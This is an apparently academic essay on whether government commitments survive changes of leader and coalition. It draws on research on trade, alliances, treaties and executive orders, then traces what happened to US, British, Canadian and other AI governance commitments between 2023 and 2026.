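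Both parties have a reason to keep an alliance that protects everyone, but they have opposing interests on tariffs. Each may need the support of half the electorate, but they draw that support from different industries and regions, so the way leaders are selected does little to keep tariff policy steady.

Legislatures may not constrain a new leader. Legislators also represent steel towns and farming districts, so a new majority may want the same change as the leader. In the United States, Congress has also given presidents much of its power over tariffs. Trump imposed his 2018 steel tariffs under a 1962 law, without a new vote in Congress.

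Still, an issue can divide society without dividing the two coalitions, as trade did when Trump and Joe Biden competed for the same blue-collar voters. How exposed a commitment is depends on whether its winners support one party and its losers the other.

Some research on trade disputes suggests the opposite. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) used Leeds and Mattes's data on coalitions to study complaints at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a government can formally accuse another of breaking trade rules. They found that a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a new dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where it may have reduced the risk.

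Both results can be right. A government can raise a tariff up to the maximum it has promised at the WTO, or subsidize its own producers within the rules. Imports will change, but its trading partners may have no grounds for a complaint. New coalitions in democracies may therefore change trade policy mostly in ways that their countries' legal commitments allow. However, a dispute begins only if another government thinks a case is worth bringing, so a lack of complaints does not prove that a country kept its commitments.

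### Does a binding form protect a promise?

Trump's treatment of two trade agreements suggests that legal form matters even among commitments on the same subject. In January 2017, days after taking office, he withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Obama had signed but Congress had never approved. NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, had been in force since 1994 under an act of Congress. Trump disliked it too, but he renegotiated it, and Congress approved its replacement, the USMCA.

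However, companies had spent more than twenty years building factories and supply chains around NAFTA and had built none around the other agreement. Those companies may have done more than the law to protect North American trade.

The United States can make a binding international agreement in several ways. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both chambers, and Congress often approves such agreements in advance through a general law. A president can also make some agreements alone. All of these are equally binding under international law.

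In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested whether treaties and executive agreements last equally long. He followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, of which 5 percent were treaties. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. He used a Cox survival model and adjusted for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the model.

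In the working paper, Nyarko puts the probability that a typical agreement signed in 1982 had broken down by 2012 at 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. These numbers seem to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time and can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. A cumulative hazard of H converts into a probability as follows:

probability of ending = 1 − exp(−H)

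The formula gives about 14 percent for the treaty and 39 percent for the executive agreement, which match the 0.14 and 0.4 that Nyarko reports from his survival curves. The gap is a little smaller than in his headline figures, but still large.

Nyarko attributes the greater durability of treaties at least partly to the political effort they require. A president who works to win over two thirds of the Senate is probably serious about the promise. If so, treaties should have a bigger advantage over executive agreements when the president has little support in the Senate. In Nyarko's data, treaties had a 73 percent lower risk of ending than executive agreements when support was low and a 69 percent lower risk when it was high. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny, and he calls this evidence preliminary.

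A more basic problem is that many executive agreements are designed to be short. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, points out that Nyarko does not account for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. For example, the United States made four agreements with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s to supply farm goods. The governments changed the products and quantities each time to suit the market, and their cooperation outlived each agreement. In Nyarko's data, such an agreement would count as ended once it expired, even if both sides had kept all their promises.

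Koremenos checked 76 American agreements from a random sample of those registered with the United Nations. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have a fixed term. Some of the gap Nyarko found is therefore probably due to agreements expiring rather than being ended early, though her figures do not show how much.

She also warns against treating an agreement's long duration as a sign of serious commitment. The United States once joined a series of fixed-term agreements that limited coffee exports to support prices, despite its usual belief in free markets. In her view, this was arguably a deeper commitment than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but required little change in American conduct.

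Another limitation of Nyarko's study is that it compares how long treaties and executive agreements last but does not test whether executive agreements are more likely to end when a new party takes power. Leeds and Savun's comparison of ratified and less formal alliances is too imprecise to settle the question. It is plausible that treaties protect promises from new coalitions, but the statistical evidence for this is thin.

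Even a treaty may be easy to leave. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that most modern agreements let a member withdraw lawfully, often just by giving notice, and he lists changes in what domestic interest groups want among the reasons states do so. A notice period gives other governments time to respond and may let a successor reconsider, but the successor need not do so. In 1975, Gerald Ford's administration gave two years' notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization. Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, let the withdrawal take effect. The United States rejoined in 1980, still under Carter.

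A political commitment usually has no notice period, and a new leader can just stop acting on it. According to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022), these commitments increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements. Often nobody announces that one has ended, so Nyarko's study would be hard to repeat for political commitments.

### Orders that a successor can revoke

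Presidents sometimes carry out international promises through executive orders, which direct the federal government without a new act of Congress. A successor can revoke them just as easily. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, analyzed orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depended on both its original features and later changes in the political climate.

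*Executive action that lasts*, an article in the Journal of Public Policy that repeats and extends Thrower's analysis, reports that presidents have never revoked about 75 percent of executive orders. A change of party in the White House made revocation more likely, but mainly for orders with continuing effects that a new president could still alter. Orders that immediately moved government staff or property were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked; revoking an order would not, for example, bring back land that a president had already given away.

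Many of the revocations were routine cleanup. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 others, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These make up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data, and her main results weaken when she leaves out Reagan's order. An order can also stay on the books after officials have stopped enforcing it, so the 75 percent is not a measure of how many policies survived.

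Organized interests may partly explain which commitments last. *Persistent unilateral action* presents a mathematical model in which the power of interest groups determines whether a president's action outlives the presidency. If an order pays companies to build something, those companies will lobby the next president to continue the payments. Companies that an order requires to file reports may instead lobby to end the requirement, and the people who benefit from the information are unlikely to organize. The reporting order is therefore more exposed, even though both orders have the same legal form.

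### How democracies draft for the future

Governments know that circumstances and leaders change, and they can write their promises to allow for this. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders suffer serious political damage at home for breaking a promise, so they avoid making ones they may not want to keep. The researchers examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. In 171 of these (32 percent), the members promised only to consult each other in a crisis and did not commit in advance to fight or stay neutral.

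An alliance had an estimated 20 percent chance of requiring only consultation if none of its founding members was a democracy, 35 percent if half were and 55 percent if all were. These estimates adjust for outside threats, shared interests, the number of members and whether a member was at war.

Democracies were also more careful about promises to fight. Defence pacts made only by democracies were more likely than those made only by nondemocracies to limit when members had to help. Of the 260 defence pacts in the data, 116 had such limits. When the United States joined the Southeast Asian defence treaty, for example, it limited its duty to fight to cases of communist aggression, so it would not have to help Pakistan in a war with India. This result is less secure than the one on consultation, because it was weaker when comparing alliances that had any democratic member with those that had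 none.

These findings concern caution about a country's future interests more than fear of the next government. Chiba and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean uncertainty about what future leaders will want. Later governments enter their argument in one way, because legislators who must approve an alliance may expect to be in power when an ally asks for help.

They cite a 2012 article by Mattes for a different argument, which is directly about successors. A leader who wants to cooperate but expects to lose power to opponents with other preferences may choose a strong commitment because they will find it harder to break. Both arguments could be right, since a leader who is sure of a policy may try to lock it in, while one who is unsure may keep the wording loose.

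Loose wording makes promises look more reliable than they are. A state that promised only to consult can hold one meeting and then stay out of a war without breaking its word. When a weak commitment survives a change of coalition, this may therefore show only that it required very little.

### AI commitments as a type

Most of the promises governments made to one another about AI in 2023 and 2024 were political commitments. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on testing AI models together. Governments made these promises without a vote in their legislatures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was domestic policy, but it helped turn general promises about safety into duties for companies. Among other things, it required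 developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

The main exception to the nonbinding pattern was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it.

AI commitments were therefore highly exposed on two of the three dimensions, because leaders controlled them almost completely and international law hardly bound anyone. Whether they resemble trade depends on how far they divided society, which is harder to say.

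AI policy may divide leaders' coalitions as trade does. A handful of large developers bear most of the cost of testing and reporting, and they can afford lobbyists, while the public benefits from the prevention of accidents, which nobody notices. American parties had also begun to take sides. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. If the comparison with trade holds, the size of a democratic leader's coalition will do little to protect AI commitments. They could even be more exposed than trade agreements, because most of them have no notice period and no act of Congress behind them.

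Most of the promises, however, placed little burden on anyone. The Bletchley Declaration required nothing of companies, so in this respect it was closer to a UN vote, and coalition changes had no detectable effect on how democracies voted there. Not every developer stood to lose, either. Several had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, and a company that sells in many countries may prefer one set of tests to several. Protection from a dangerous AI system would also benefit supporters of every party, much as an alliance does.

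The trade result is an uncertain guide because it describes changes in imports, and evidence from WTO disputes suggests that new democratic governments often stay within their legal commitments, though few such commitments existed for AI.

It makes more sense to divide AI commitments by what they require than to give them all one label.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Who bears the cost | Closest comparison |
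|---|---|---|---|
| General declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Almost nobody | UN votes |
| Cooperation between government testers | US–British memorandum, 2024 | Mainly taxpayers | A promise to consult |
| Reporting duties for developers | Biden's executive order, 2023 | A few large companies | Trade |
| Binding convention | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Depends on how each state applies it | Alliances in legal form, but not necessarily in subject |

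By this reasoning, reporting duties are the most exposed, because well-organized companies have a reason to seek their repeal and a new leader can revoke them unilaterally. Cooperation between government testers should be somewhat safer, because a new leader may find the staff and shared work useful, and it imposes few direct costs on companies.

Whether a new leader will keep a declaration is harder to predict. The leader gains little by dropping it but also loses little, so the decision may depend on whether rejecting the predecessor's promise would please the new leader's supporters. If the leader keeps the declaration, other governments still need to check whether anyone is acting on it.

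## United States AI commitments after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He kept the government institute that tests AI models, under a new name, and in September 2026 he agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. All three decisions followed the same change in supporting coalition, which therefore cannot explain why the administration dropped some commitments and kept or added others.

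The table lists the main American commitments on AI from before January 2025 and their status in early December 2026. The executive order and the institute were domestic, but American promises abroad depended on them.

| Date | Commitment | Audience | Legal form | Action by Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD principles on AI | Members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies | Nonbinding recommendation | None | Kept |
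| February 2023 | Declaration on responsible military use of AI | Nearly 60 endorsing states | Political commitment | None | Dormant |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Domestic | Executive order | None | Ended, January 2025 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Domestic, but announced in London | Decision of the Commerce Department | Some funding in 2024 | Renamed, June 2025 |
| November 2023 and May 2024 | Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations | Other signatories | Political commitments | None | Not renewed in Paris, February 2025 |
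| April 2024 | Memorandum on testing models together | Britain | Nonbinding memorandum | None | Kept |
| May 2024 | Talks on AI risks | China | No published agreement | None | Lapsed under Biden, revived in 2026 |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Other signatories | Treaty, signed but not ratified | None | Dormant |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, which promised a UN scientific panel on AI | All UN members | Political commitment | None | Partly abandoned in 2026 |
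| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Nine other members | Political commitment | None | Renamed in December 2025, kept |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | China | Leaders' statement | A related statement of policy, December 2024 | Apparently kept |

### The executive order

Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It contained no commitments to other governments, but American officials at the summit could point to duties that already applied to American companies, chiefly to report safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office, so the reporting system was still incomplete when Trump stopped it.

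Three days after the revocation, a second order directed officials to identify any action taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

Among the cases in the table, the evidence that a coalition change caused the outcome is strongest for the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform promised the repeal before the election, so the link between Trump's party and the outcome does not depend on inferring his supporters' wishes from his later actions. The platform made no such promise about the testing institute, the summits or talks with China.

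### Summit declarations

In May 2024 the United States joined nine other countries and the European Union in the Seoul Declaration, which built on the Bletchley Declaration and called for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The United States later refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but it did not renounce either earlier declaration.

The United States did sign the declaration at the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration contained voluntary initiatives and no firm commitments. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

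Trump refused the Paris declaration but accepted the Indian one. His supporting coalition was the same on both occasions and the declarations were equally nonbinding, so something else must explain the difference. The Paris statement emphasized "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the Indian hosts concentrated on spreading AI's economic benefits. Trump had also announced a trade deal with India earlier that month and may not have wanted to embarrass the host.

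### The institute and its network

The revocation of Biden's order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because the order never named it. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to carry out some of the order's tasks, and its future was still in doubt for several months. Its first director left in February 2025, and none of its staff went to Paris with the American delegation.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, he told CAISI to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. Lutnick presented the change as a break with using national security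 as a pretext for regulation. Much of the practical work continued, however. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the kind of work that the 2024 memorandum between the two countries was meant to support.

The international network has a similar history. It held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. A year later, in San Diego, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become the coordinator and listed the United States among the ten members.

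The United States remained active in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and drew on its own draft guidance there. By its next meeting, in Seoul in 2026, the network had completed its first guidance document for outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and bring out a model's full capabilities, among other topics. The guidance builds mainly on a NIST document.

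Under Leeds and Savun's rule for alliances, a commitment remains the same unless its members' main duties change. By that rule, the renamed network is still the same commitment. Its members never had strong duties, and they have exchanged methods for testing AI both before and after the renaming.

The American reasons for belonging to the network have changed. NIST's notice lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and does not mention safety. It also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although CAISI did not have that name until seven months later. The administration seems willing to treat this part of Biden's policy as its own.

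The network has probably lost some of its support. At the San Francisco meeting, the United States announced that USAID, its foreign aid agency, would provide $3.8 million for work on safe AI in poorer countries. The administration closed USAID in 2025. A partner that had counted on that money would have less reason than a testing laboratory to say that the United States kept its word.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

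The United States launched its declaration on military AI in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. States that endorse it agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee the most consequential military uses of AI and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties.

The Trump administration has not renounced the American declaration, but has shown little interest in building on it. In February 2026, at the third summit in the series that began in The Hague, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles on military AI. The United States and China refused, although the United States had endorsed the statements from the first two summits. The declaration is therefore better described as dormant than as kept, though a foreign government has no way to know whether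 the American armed forces still follow it.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this, and China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand.

The promise required little new from the United States. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed it to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Congress came close to the same position in the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, which made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A successor who abandoned the promise would have been pursuing something that almost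 nobody in either party wanted.

Trump has gone further, at least in words. After he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI generally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target mid-battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

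If the understanding holds, the Lima promise remains in place and has been expanded. So far, the only evidence of the understanding is an American minister's account of a conversation, which is weaker than a joint text.

### The convention and the exits of 2026

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature. Signing a treaty does not bind a state to its terms, but it usually creates a much weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while the state decides whether to ratify. A government can end this duty by announcing that it will not join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

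Trump has not withdrawn the US signature from the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Senate has not voted on the treaty, and Biden did not ask it to in the four and a half months he had left after the signing. Although the convention is binding, it would have required less of American companies than that suggests, because American negotiators had secured a choice for each country about how to apply it to private firms. A hostile president has little to gain by attacking an unratified treaty of this kind.

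In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. None worked mainly on AI, but some worked on it as part of a wider programme. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet, had a task force on AI, and the UN University does research on how to govern it. The list did not include the OECD, which maintains the 2019 principles, or the network of testing institutes. Trump also took the United States out of the Venice Commission, a body of legal experts at the Council of Europe, but did not withdraw the American signature from the Council's AI convention.

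The administration separately gave notice in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture, effective at the end of December 2026. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, when the United States was not a member. Biden rejoined in 2023, so the withdrawal reverses his decision and ends US participation in UNESCO's work to implement the recommendation.

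The United States reversed its position more directly on the UN's plans for AI. In September 2024 it joined the consensus behind the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in 2025. In February 2026 it voted to appoint the panel's 40 members, with 117 countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel went ahead, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva that July.

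### No to global governance, yes to talks with China

American officials explained their position most fully at a meeting of friendly governments in Washington in June 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, attacked what he called the "myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed the year before. His colleague Jacob Helberg argued that governments should focus more on AI's opportunities than on restricting it. Both men objected to organizations with authority over AI, especially ones that China might lead, but not to international statements as such, since they were promoting a declaration that more than 20 countries supported.

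US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but did not meet on the subject again in Biden's remaining eight months. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Those talks took place in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, which overlooks the Geneva meeting. The dialogue had therefore lapsed before the coalition changed, and Trump revived it.

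The two sides of the policy were on display in a single week that September:

- On Sunday the 20th, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out controls on chip exports.
- On Monday, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. The United States abstained, as Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, reports.
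- On Tuesday, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.
- On Friday, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

Trump spoke less than an hour after António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for more oversight. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, writes that Trump compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which he also dismissed. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, adds that Trump wanted the existing legal system to deal with any harm from AI and said the Justice Department would look into it.

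The agreement with China was modest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. The announcements do not define an incident or require either country to report one. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the steps mattered mainly because standing working groups can keep disputes from escalating.

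Trump took the same two positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global rules, while Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. That week the Commerce Department also tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The American position changed during 2026 only on direct dealings with China. On international oversight, it was the same in November as in February.

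### Five explanations for the pattern

The next table compares six decisions on some features that might explain them. It has no column for legal form because none of the five international promises was legally binding.

| Decision | New duties for AI companies | China takes part | Dedicated staff | Outcome under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Yes | No | Yes | Ended |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Refused |
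| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI | No | No | No | Dormant |
| Network of institutes | No | No | Yes | Kept |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Kept and perhaps extended |

Legal form is a poor explanation of which promises lasted. The network, the memorandum with Britain and the nuclear promise were all as easy to abandon as the series of summit declarations, but Trump kept all three. The Commerce Department could also have closed the AI Safety Institute as easily as Trump revoked the executive order, but did not. A promise can therefore last despite a weak legal form. These cases cannot show whether a stronger form would have saved the others, because no AI commitment before 2025 had the Senate's consent or an act of Congress behind it.

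The administration's choices fit a limited form of rivalry with China better than a simple rule. In this version, rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents and accidental wars, but neither wants to let the other influence how it develops AI. That would account for the incident channel, the military understanding and the continued chip controls. It explains less well why the United States refused to join 35 mostly friendly countries in a statement on military AI, unless the administration did not want to accept limits that China had refused. Simpler rules conflict with more of the record. If the administration avoided any promise that included China, it would have rejected the New Delhi declaration and the incident channel. If it valued promises because they restrained China, it should have seen some appeal in the Paris declaration, which China signed.

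The position of industry is harder to judge because companies disagree. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, which may help explain why it survived. But Trump does not simply follow the leading developers. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight he had just rejected. The twenty-country proposal also resembled one of Anthropic's. Trump's policy could still reflect the wishes of industry as a whole, since investors, chipmakers and other developers may have wanted exactly that policy.

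The remaining possible explanations are the subject of each promise and the president's own views. Trump's administration kept promises about measuring AI, securing it and avoiding nuclear accidents, and dropped those about regulating companies or giving international bodies a role. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Xi, who also leads a country racing to develop it. Because the president's opinion varies with the subject of the promise in nearly every case, evidence from only one president can't separate the effects of the two.

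If the only evidence that Trump dislikes multilateral bodies is that he rejects them, using his dislike to explain the rejections is circular. His first term provides some independent evidence, but it does not fit a simple dislike of such bodies. In 2019 his administration backed the OECD principles, and their supporters included Kratsios, the official who later rejected global governance in New Delhi. In 2020 it joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international group set up by France and Canada. Either the views of Trump and his officials changed between the terms, or they always distinguished between groups of democracies that issue advice and a UN process in which China has a say. The OECD principles are still in place, which slightly favours the second explanation.

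Dedicated staff may matter more than these discussions suggest. In the table, the military declaration and the network differ only in that the network has dedicated staff, and the network lasted better. People who test models can give a new leader useful work, such as an assessment of a Chinese model's weaknesses, and can describe it in whatever terms the leader prefers. The comparison is weak evidence, because it rests on one pair of cases that also differ in ways the table doesn't cover. The executive order shows that staff don't protect a commitment when the new leader dislikes the duties themselves.

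This record fits quite well with the ranking of AI commitments by what they require, in which reporting duties are the most vulnerable and cooperation between testers is somewhat safer. But anyone ranking these commitments in 2026 already knows how the American cases turned out, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction.

### Why the alliance result survives either way

These events do not test the research on alliances. Its finding of no detectable effect in democracies was not a forecast of whether Trump would revoke Biden's order or refuse to sign in Paris. An average effect near zero is compatible with many individual reversals, and the AI promises were not the kind of agreement the researchers studied. None contained a military obligation, and most of the changes since 2025 have been refusals, renamings and neglect, which would not be counted as premature termination in the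 alliance data.

Nor does a longer list of American commitments provide much more information. Suppose the fates of *n* promises under one president have a correlation of ρ, because the same few people decide them all. For estimating how often promises fall after a coalition change, they are worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the eleven commitments in the first table amount to 11/6, or fewer than two, independent observations. Even that figure is too high, because all eleven went through the same coalition change in the same month. Adding fifty more American commitments would not show how they would have fared if Kamala Harris, another Democrat, had won in 2024.

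The record before 2025 is too short to show how often governments drop AI commitments when the coalition in power stays the same. Apart from the OECD principles, the oldest commitment in the table was less than two years old when Biden left office, and the network had existed for two months. The Geneva talks with China do show that a commitment can be dropped without a change of coalition.

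## AI commitments in other countries, with and without a change of coalition

We cannot observe what would have happened to American AI commitments under a different president from January 2025. But Britain, Canada, South Korea and several other countries had made many of the same commitments, and some of them also changed governments in 2024 or 2025. If coalition change puts AI commitments at risk, countries where a different party took power should have dropped more of them than countries where the same party stayed in power.

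### Britain

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit, founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. Labour replaced it in July 2024. For its first seven months, the new government kept everything it had inherited, and at first it promised to do more. Labour's manifesto had pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In the King's Speech that July, where a new government lists the laws it plans to pass, Labour said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on the day the treaty opened for signature.

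Then, on 11 February 2025, the British government refused to sign the Paris statement. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements at the same summit, including one on cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said it was hard to tell which part the government disagreed with. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that some observers suspected Britain wanted to side with the United States. A minister denied this the next day, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a real change of policy.

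Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw the change as a move away from safety, but the AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told UKAuthority, a news site on digital government, that his institute had focused on security from the start.

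The institute's later work supports Hogarth. In a statement to Parliament that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that the institute would study dangers from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*. They attribute Britain's expertise in AI to both Conservative and Labour governments.

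The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the promised AI bill. That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told a partner outlet of Breese's publication that this was overstated, since a developer who copies material without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit.

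Labour both made and shelved this promise, so a change of coalition cannot explain the delay. It could explain Labour's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, because a Conservative government had signed the earlier declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

Britain also changed leaders without a change of coalition in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. Within days Burnham scrapped the national digital ID scheme, which Starmer had already made voluntary (Ball 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He also broke up the technology department and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*).

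A new leader from the same party could therefore reverse a prominent policy in a week. On AI safety, however, Burnham went further than Starmer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He wants governments to agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage risks. He also offered the institute's help to other countries. But he did not commit to a new AI law, as *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) points out.

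### Canada and Australia

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put duties on developers of high-impact systems. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament so that the Liberals could choose his successor, which ended every unfinished bill, including this one. Mark Carney took office 67 days later. The change of leader contributed to the bill's failure only by interrupting Parliament, not by bringing in a leader with different supporters.

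Carney's government could have reintroduced the bill but chose not to. In his first speech as AI minister, in June 2025, Evan Solomon said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to the radio station CKOM. Later that month he told The Logic (2025), a business news site, that he might revive parts of the bill. He still promised legislation in the autumn, but remarked that "minority governments have their own climate", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*. The Liberals' lack of a majority is therefore another possible reason for the delay. The AI strategy that the government published a year later concentrated on jobs, sovereignty and AI adoption. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found little in it on safety.

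Canada's international promises lasted better. Canada was still in the network of testing institutes in December 2025, and by late 2026 it was asking for more international oversight than before. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) describes a campaign by Carney and Solomon for a "global technology stability board".

Australia changed its AI policy while keeping the same leader and governing party. In September 2024 Anthony Albanese's Labor government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its national AI plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied on existing laws. The government had announced an AI safety institute a week before publishing the plan. Like Britain and Canada, Australia retreated from regulating developers while continuing to support model testing.

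### South Korea, Japan and Germany

South Korea's governing coalition clearly changed in June 2025, when Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president after the Constitutional Court had removed the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Yoon had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and his government had opened a safety institute. Under Lee, South Korea stayed in the international network and hosted its 2026 meeting.

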